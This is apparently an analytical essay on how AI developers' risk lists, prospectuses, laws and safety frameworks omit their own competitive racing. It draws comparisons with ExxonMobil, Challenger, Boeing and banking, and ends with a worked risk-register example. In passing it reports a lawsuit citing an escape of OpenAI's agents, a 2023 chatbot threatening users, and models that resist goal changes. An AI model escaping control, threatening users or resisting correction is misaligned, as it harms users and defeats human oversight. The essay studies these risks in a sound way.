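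Difficulty of measurement is a weak reason to leave racing off a general list, because OpenAI lists social tension and shifts in dominant values, which are at least as hard to measure as the effect of a launch. The difficulty is a better reason to leave racing out of a framework, where every tracked category needs a threshold that engineers can test. Even there, a developer can easily measure some of the conduct, such as how many days its testers had with the final version of a model and whether a launch date moved after a rival's announcement. OpenAI could have counted its testing days, but the public learned about its shortened tests from anonymous sources in April 2025.

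Nor is the subject too vague to write about, since OpenAI's GPT-4 system card and Anthropic's February risk report both discuss acceleration.

### Whose racing do developers name?

If self-interest contributes to the omission, developers should find it easier to see racing in their rivals than in themselves, and they often do. In Google DeepMind's paper the incautious developer is another company, and in OpenAI's framework a rival makes the careless release. Anthropic explains its existence in similar terms. In a passage from Claude's constitution that Lansing quotes, it prefers having safety-focused laboratories at the frontier to leaving it to "developers less focused on safety".

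Some developers have named their own competitive conduct as a risk. OpenAI did so in its Charter and GPT-4 system card, Anthropic in its risk report, Pachocki in his September essay, and Amodei when he wrote that being ahead "accelerates the field". There are too many such cases to explain the omission simply as companies refusing to admit their part.

A better test is to compare how a developer's statements about its rivals and about itself affect its obligations. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards when a rival is careless. Anthropic concedes that it may be speeding up its rivals, but its policy doesn't require any change as a result. Developers can therefore loosen their obligations in response to a rival's haste, but almost never have to tighten them because of their own. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead is a partial exception, since its own position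 in the race would oblige it to act.

I would expect this pattern from a company that admits things when doing so does it little harm, so it is the best evidence that the omission is self-serving.

Developers could offer the innocent explanation that a policy has to provide for events a company does not control, such as a rival's release, whereas the company can change its own conduct whenever it likes. But companies regularly write rules to bind themselves later because they expect to be under pressure then. For this reason, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve some risk reports.

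People can also be sincere and still describe a race in a way that suits them. An executive who brings a launch forward after a rival's announcement sees the decision as a response to the rival, while the rival's executives see their own announcement as the response. Each company can then list the other's haste as a danger and its own as a necessity without intending to mislead the public.

### What Anthropic tells investors

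A prospectus is a useful comparison because securities law changes a company's incentives. In most public documents, an admission can only hurt the company, but when it sells shares, it can also get into trouble for leaving out an important risk. If fear of the courts keeps developers quiet about their own competitive conduct, their prospectuses should mention some of it.

Anthropic filed its S-1 prospectus on 26 October 2026. By Chakravorti's account, it spent 69,800 words on risks, about 30% of the filing. Beatrice Nolan thought the disclosures were perhaps the wildest any company had made before going public. Her article *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) lists misaligned models, cyberattacks, concentrated power and harm so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had downplayed the danger "quite a lot".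 Both judgements can be right, because the warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive, Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

Anthropic does name its own pace as a danger in the filing. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes its warning to investors that it might not notice a "significant acceleration in our rate of development" until afterwards. Anthropic says that if its capabilities then outpaced its safety, alignment and security measures, it might be unable to assess or reduce the risks. It also warns that because its models write much of its code and do more and more of its research, misaligned behaviour could damage that work or the training of later models. Anthropic's managers chose to hand research to Claude, so here the company lists one of its own choices as a source of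 risk.

This fits the legal explanation, since Anthropic was more willing to list its own speed as a risk once leaving it out could cost the company money. But Anthropic writes about acceleration far more as something it might fail to notice than as something it has decided to pursue.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as Anthropic's plan to pursue recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop". In his summary, this is the company's core business plan, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't pursue it. Investors thus learn that the same activity is dangerous and commercially necessary. In November, Amodei asked for a legal limit on how fast this activity can proceed.

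Anthropic can fairly deny that it gives investors and the public opposite messages. It tells investors that it has advocated industry-wide standards to keep AI capabilities from advancing faster than safety, and that such rules could slow its growth. It tells both groups that it would accept a slower race if its competitors had to slow down too. Mowshowitz concluded from its prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. Five weeks later it delayed a large training run by itself, so on this occasion it behaved better than he had expected.

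The larger difference is who bears the harm. Chakravorti has compiled a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam. Its cases include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on software. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to people who hold no shares. The obvious reply is that a prospectus exists to warn investors about losing money, as The State of AI says of risk factors in general. Anthropic also publishes risk reports for everyone else.

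Chakravorti's request is still reasonable for Anthropic. The company describes itself on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Those people would include anyone harmed because Anthropic had made its rivals hurry.

The filing also describes how Anthropic might restrain itself by delaying a release, restricting access or withholding a model from general use, depending on its assessments. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to do this would survive a missed revenue target, and suggests that before any launch, a company's finance chief should work out what a 90-day delay would cost. Investors would learn a good deal about competitive conduct from that estimate.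 By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and can easily afford to miss a quarter's target, but it has also committed roughly $800 billion, about six times its present cash, to computing that earns nothing while idle.

SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, is a second example. Its S-1 presented AI laws in the European Union, California and New York as risks to xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). A law that slows down a reckless company is a danger to its investors but may protect everyone else. A list of risks can therefore be honest and complete for one group of readers while leaving out what matters most to another.

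### The lawsuit of November 2026

Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Seventeen days later, four nonprofits used them in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits sued in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models.

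Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and similar incidents, then turns to the companies' own warnings. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the plaintiffs write. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, with great companies along the way, as well as Elon Musk on "summoning the demon", Amodei on a 25% chance that things go very badly, and Mark Zuckerberg on keeping control of superintelligence. They also use Anthropic's statement about insurers, from a two-day-old amended prospectus.

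The plaintiffs also cite Google DeepMind's taxonomy in the complaint, for the view that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity". The paper became evidence against Google even though it contains almost nothing about Google DeepMind's own competitive conduct.

The companies published statements about extinction for years, which counts against the legal explanation in its simplest form. A lawyer who wanted to protect them would have deleted those statements first, because they are more quotable than anything about release schedules. The suit also did not stop Amodei from announcing on 30 November that Anthropic needed more time for safety work, which a plaintiff could easily quote.

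Fear of lawsuits may still explain the omission. A general warning shows that a company knew its product might be dangerous. If the company also wrote that it had cut a month of tests to beat a rival, it would identify the decision that made the product more dangerous, which is the kind of thing a plaintiff usually needs to prove. Lawyers might therefore allow broad warnings about risks to humanity but remove a statement about rushing a launch. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they have done so.

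Anthropic also warns investors that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny than "less transparent competitors" receive. If that is true, candour puts a developer at a disadvantage, and voluntary lists will tend to omit whatever is most useful to an opponent. Requiring every developer to disclose the same facts about testing and release would remove the disadvantage. But silence has legal risks too. Before the filing, The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic underplayed the danger to investors, it would be contradicting its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, who had said publicly that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%.

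Unlike the developers, the nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta classify dangers by what companies do. They call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). They also argue that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable" (quoted in Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). This argument is close to the charge that the omission is self-serving, because a company that calls its product inevitable need not list its decision to build it as a risk.

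These remain allegations. When Bot Mutiny reported on the case the day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. A judge could reject the claim without deciding whether racing is dangerous, for example by ruling that legislators should decide such questions.

### ExxonMobil and its customers

Researchers have studied in detail how another industry described a danger it helped cause. In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, Supran and Oreskes (2021) examined 180 of the oil company's documents on climate change, including internal papers, peer-reviewed articles and advertorials (paid advertisements written as opinion pieces) from *The New York Times*.

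They used three methods. The first, a corpus comparison, shows which words are unusually common in one group of documents. In a hypothetical example, if "demand" made up 40 of every 10,000 words in the advertorials but only 10 in the internal papers, the company would seem to be stressing it in public. The second, a topic model, uses machine learning to find groups of words that tend to occur together, so the researchers don't have to choose the themes beforehand. Third, they read the advertorials for recurring frames, or ways of presenting a problem and who should solve it.

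Supran and Oreskes found that ExxonMobil overemphasised some terms in public and avoided others. The company wrote of climate "risk", which made a known harm sound uncertain, and of consumers' energy "demand", which drew attention away from its own supply of fossil fuels. They concluded that this language made continued dependence on fossil fuels seem normal and placed responsibility on individuals. They compared it to the tobacco industry's strategy of shifting responsibility onto smokers.

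Some of this carries over to AI. A developer that classifies a harm as misuse directs attention to the customer, as ExxonMobil did with the word "demand". The closer parallel is the premise that supply will continue anyway. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that makes sense "if powerful AI is coming regardless". OpenAI writes that AI "will bring rapid change". Both companies are helping to bring about what they describe. Rivals might well build it without them, but other companies would also have sold oil if ExxonMobil had stopped.

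The comparison fails in other respects. ExxonMobil played down the danger, according to Supran and Oreskes, while AI developers tell the public that their products might kill everyone. It is also much fairer to blame a terrorist who asks a chatbot about viruses than a motorist who burns petrol, because the motorist is using the product as its seller intended. Developers accept a duty to prevent misuse and spend money on safeguards, whereas ExxonMobil, in its language about demand, left the work of reducing emissions largely to its customers.

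The most important difference is that Supran and Oreskes could compare what ExxonMobil wrote privately with what it told newspaper readers, which made their claims about its public emphasis much stronger. A similar study of AI developers would need drafts of their taxonomies, lawyers' comments on those drafts and internal discussions of launch dates. If the San Francisco case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents, they may obtain some of this material, though the companies could probably withhold their lawyers' advice.

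## How do outside taxonomies, laws and other industries classify competitive pressure?

Writers outside the AI companies have listed racing among the risks of AI for years. Some treat it as a kind of risk, others as a cause of many risks or a reason why risks are hard to manage. Lawmakers have mostly defined risk by what a model can do. In spaceflight, aviation and banking, governments made organisations confront schedule or commercial pressure only after serious failures.

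### Lists written outside the companies

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is the clearest example of an outside taxonomy that lists competitive pressure. It divides the danger into four "risk sources": malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use and rogue AIs resemble Google DeepMind's categories of misuse and misalignment. The other two concern the people who build and deploy AI. In an AI race, competitive pressure leads companies or states to deploy AI unsafely, although this is in nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidents that complex organisations bring on themselves, for example by suppressing employees' concerns.

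Hendrycks and colleagues also name companies. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said "A race starts today" when the company launched an AI search engine in February 2023, weeks before its chatbot threatened users. They write that OpenAI gave up its purely nonprofit structure to keep pace with richer rivals, and that Anthropic, founded by safety-minded OpenAI employees, now adds to the competitive pressure.

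Listing the AI race separately from organisational risks has a practical advantage. To address the race, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI, none of which a company can supply alone. To reduce organisational risks, they recommend audits, several layers of defence and better information security, which a company could start on immediately. A developer that leaves racing to governments would therefore still have to deal with its organisational risks. Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate how much either adds to the danger, but they think a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

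*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which draws on 86 documents, lists 13 kinds of systemic risk and 50 sources of that risk in separate tables. "Dangerous development races" is one of the sources, alongside terrorists' access to AI and biased training data. This is probably the most accurate classification, since a race harms people by making other things go wrong. But the taxonomy only describes the literature and doesn't assess which sources of risk matter.

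*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls race dynamics a "risk amplifier". The term fits because race dynamics can make misuse, misalignment and accidents more likely at the same time. But amplifiers are outside the main risk categories, so a company that copied only those categories into its safety framework would leave out race dynamics.

The two international reports for governments leave competition out of their main categories. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that strong competitive pressure can lead developers to reduce risks less thoroughly. In the second, Bengio and colleagues discuss competition as a market failure, not as one of their three categories of risk. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI saw a draft, but the independent writing team had full control of the text. If independent writers make the same choice as the companies, self-interest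 can't be the only explanation.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) shows that most AI risk taxonomies leave out competitive dynamics. Its March 2026 version includes 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and similar documents, and sorts most of the risks into 24 groups, which 272 experts later rated. Competitive dynamics appeared in 21% of the documents and made up 1% of the risks, while cyberattacks and weapons appeared in 60% of the documents. In the first version, competitive dynamics appeared in 12% of the documents, Slattery told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy.

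The 21% may understate how often researchers think about racing. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that focused on sources of risk, and a careful writer might classify racing as a source. The figure is a better measure of how often racing appears in general lists of risks.

Six of the taxonomies they coded had lead authors at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. None of the six includes competitive dynamics, although two of them cover 15 and 16 of the 24 groups. This is very weak evidence that Google's researchers avoid the subject more than others do, because the category is rare across the taxonomies as a whole. If each document had a 21% chance of including it, all six would omit it about 24% of the time (0.79⁶ ≈ 0.24).

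Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues could classify by timing, only 13% arise before a model is deployed, and 62% arise afterwards. Developers mostly decide how fast to scale before deployment. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to deployed systems could hide threats from development itself. They recommend that companies use all 24 groups as a checklist in design reviews, so a developer that followed their advice would have to discuss competition before each launch.

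### Three laws that define risk by the model

The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A launch date is not a capability, so a hurried launch can't itself be a systemic risk, but it could be a source of one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, defines a source as any factor that "might give rise to systemic risk", alone or with other factors.

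The code lists 37 possible sources. Fourteen are capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and ten are propensities, such as a tendency to resist changes to the model's goals. The remaining 13 include weak security, the number of users and "release and distribution strategies". Competition is not on the list. The list is explicitly non-exhaustive, so a developer could add competition or count a hurried launch as part of a release strategy, but that phrase more naturally refers to who gets a model and in what form than to when it comes out.

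Some of the code's other provisions come closer to competitive conduct. Signatories must:

- estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, which amounts to a forecast of their own scaling;
- review their framework if they change how they develop models in a way that could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable;
- record each time they failed to follow their framework, and why.

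The last of these could create a record of racing. If staff skipped a required test because a rival was about to launch, an honest explanation would have to mention the rival. But if the framework never required the test, there would be nothing to record.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk arising from what a "frontier developer" does. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the risk must be that the company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of an advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to very large financial losses. Releasing a model too early counts as deployment, but the definition does not address why the company released it when it did.

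The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer on the law, summarises catastrophic risk as the risk that "a frontier model could" contribute to catastrophic harm, provide expert help with weapons, commit crimes without meaningful human intervention or evade control. This summary is useful to engineers, who can test models for these abilities, but it omits the developer, whose decisions the statute mentions.

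The Future of Privacy Forum compared California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act when RAISE was still a bill. Under the bill, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If a company skipped a test and raised the chance of a disaster from 1% to 3%, the disaster would be foreseeable, and a court might well call the added risk material, but the disaster would still be far from probable. The bill therefore would have covered few hurried launches, although it referred to the developer's activities more directly than many safety frameworks do. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

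None of these definitions names competitive pressure as a source of risk. Europe's code gives developers the most scope to include it, and California's law could cover the results of a rushed decision, but a developer can comply with either without mentioning competitors.

### Space shuttles, aircraft and banks

Hendrycks and colleagues cite several older disasters. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months and delivered it early, with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear-end collision. At Bhopal in India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, the plant's owners had cut maintenance and training as profits fell. The Pinto is the better example of racing, because a company with falling profits may cut costs even if no rival is about to launch a product.

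The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission that investigated traced the physical cause to a failed seal in a booster rocket, but it also gave a whole chapter to pressures on the system. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990, which strained training and the supply of spare parts. The commission told NASA to set a flight rate that matched its resources. Most of this pressure came from the country's reliance on the shuttle and from NASA's own promises, which shows that a schedule can become dangerous without pressure from a competitor.

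Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In its 2020 report, the US House committee on transportation listed production pressure among its main findings and described the financial pressure on Boeing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. It linked that pressure to efforts to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Later that year, Congress required aircraft manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are organised procedures for finding and controlling hazards. It also acted against managers who interfere with employees certifying aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

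British banking regulators use the term "conduct risk" for the risk that a bank's behaviour will harm its customers or the markets. The term became prominent after the 2008 financial crisis and scandals over mis-sold insurance and the rigging of LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark. Since 2016, banks have had to give named senior managers responsibility for particular areas, and regulators can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The Financial Conduct Authority also has a legal objective to promote effective competition, which it evidently considers compatible with holding managers responsible for how their banks compete.

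| Industry | Pressure | Who made organisations address it | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceflight | Flight schedule | Presidential commission | Loss of *Challenger* |
| Aircraft | Competition with Airbus | House committee, then Congress | Two crashes |
| Banking | Sales, bonuses and trading profits | Parliament and regulators | Financial crisis and scandals |

These cases show that institutions can write commercial pressure into their rules, but not how much that pressure raises the chance of an accident. Nearly every aircraft maker faces competitors and deadlines, but investigators work backwards from disasters, and no commission studies the hurried projects that turned out well.

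In STAMP, an accident model developed by MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, safety depends on a hierarchy of controls that runs from legislators and regulators through executives and managers to engineers, operators and the machine. Each level sets limits on the one below and depends on accurate information from it. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a limit that safety requires. For an AI company, one limit might be that nobody outside gets a model until testers have finished testing the final version. If the chief executive sets a launch date without hearing that the tests are late, the decision and the missing report are both part of the accident, along with the flaw in the model. Engineers can use STAMP to look for such gaps before an accident happens, though no general law requires AI companies to do so.

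AI developers have written few of other industries' risk management practices into their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues note that in other industries, such arrangements help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. The scores measure what companies have written down, so some companies may do more in practice.

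The remedy would require few new practices. A company that adopted, for each criterion, the best governance practice any of the twelve had already committed to would score 75% for governance, compared with a median of 20%.

### A launch brought forward by four weeks

A risk register is a table in which an organisation records what could go wrong, what it is doing about it and who is responsible. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 30 March, after outside testers have had six weeks with the final version. It then learns that a rival will launch on 4 March, and its chief executive moves the release to 2 March, which leaves the testers two weeks.

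Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw and that testers have a 30% chance of finding such a flaw in any week. The chance that they miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, over six weeks and 0.7², or 49%, over two. Cutting testing from six weeks to two therefore raises the chance of releasing a model with an undetected flaw from about 1.2% to 4.9%.

| Field | Entry |
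|---|---|
| Cause | The company moved its release from 30 March to 2 March because a rival will launch on 4 March |
| Possible harm | An undetected flaw lets a user get help with a biological weapon |
| Added risk | Chance of releasing the flaw rises from about 1.2% to 4.9% |
| Warning sign | Outside testers have had the final version for fewer than 30 working days |
| Safeguard | Until the tests are finished and any serious flaw is fixed, only 500 vetted customers get access, and staff review their use daily |
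| Owner | The chief risk officer, who can block the general release; only the board can overrule this, in writing |

Stelling and colleagues call a warning sign like this a key risk indicator and the safeguard a key control indicator. If the first crosses its threshold, the company must meet the second. Here the company can still announce its model two days before its rival does. The general public gets the model on 30 March, when the chance of an undetected flaw is back to about 1.2%. Until then, the vetted customers bear the higher risk, but there are few of them and the company can cut off their access quickly.

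Choosing an owner for the risk is difficult. Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility for a risk into the ability to address it, the obligation to do so, and causal influence, meaning that the harm occurs if the person fails to act. The head of testing would know most about the missing four weeks but may be unable to stop a launch, and the chief executive, who could stop it, has just moved the date. A risk officer who reports to the board and whose bonus does not depend on the launch is a better owner than either.

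The answer to each of the four questions about a developer's own conduct would be yes, because the entry names the decision, lists it separately, estimates its effect and ties it to a limit. But the entry omits the effect on rivals, and if the competitor responds by cutting its own tests, the total danger could rise by much more than the entry shows. Estimating that increase would require forecasts like those OpenAI commissioned for GPT-4.

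### Vague, unverifiable or legally awkward?

Critics of such entries can fairly say that "competitive pressure" is too vague to manage. The best version of this argument is in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which says that competition often works through other mechanisms and is not "a separate initiating event". It may affect testing, safety margins or the deployment date, and an assessor has to establish those effects in each setting. On this view, a company that already lists inadequate testing would count the same danger twice if it also listed racing.

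This is a good reason for a register entry to say more than "racing". The worked entry does establish the effect in a particular setting, because it gives lost testing time as the mechanism. It also avoids double counting if the company records the rival as the cause and inadequate testing as the consequence. The company should record the cause because the remedy depends on it. If tests are short because the testers are overworked, the company can hire more of them, but if they are short because of a rival, it needs somebody with the power to refuse the new date.

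Existing frameworks are often vague. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and that many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Such words are much less precise than a count of testing days.

Verification is a more serious difficulty, because an auditor can't confirm an executive's motives and a company can always say that it moved a launch because the model was ready early. The rule should therefore depend on what people did, not why. The company could record every release it brings forward by more than a week, and the warning sign would also apply whatever the reason. Auditors could check dated plans and logs of when testers had access. A company might respond by setting absurdly late dates, or none at all, so auditors would also need to compare the testing time with that of earlier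 models.

Companies can measure pressure directly. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who helped certify aircraft for the regulator said they perceived potential undue pressure. The public learned of the survey only after the 737 MAX crashes. AI companies could ask their staff the same question every quarter, though staff would need protection to answer honestly. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of Europe's code urged the EU's AI Office to set up a dedicated whistleblower channel that allows anonymous reports.

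The strongest objection to listing competitive conduct is legal, since a plaintiff could use the entry as evidence. California's law may add to the problem. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a company that writes a strict rule about launch dates risks fines it could avoid by writing no rule. A leading developer could easily afford the fine, but it might worry more about the publicity.

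Lawmakers have partial answers. Under Europe's code, confidentiality rules protect what companies send to the AI Office, and reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The second protection doesn't cover decisions about launch dates, and neither would necessarily stop an American court from demanding the register. US aviation offers more protection. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, mechanics and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. That system doesn't excuse deliberate violations, and a decision to cut tests is deliberate, so an AI version would need different terms. It might protect companies that record a decision only if they also carry out the safeguard before launching.

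Leaving the register blank may not protect a company either, because executives who move a launch date usually discuss it in messages, which a court can also demand. The company would probably rather show a jury a register entry that lists a safeguard and an owner than an email about beating a rival to market.
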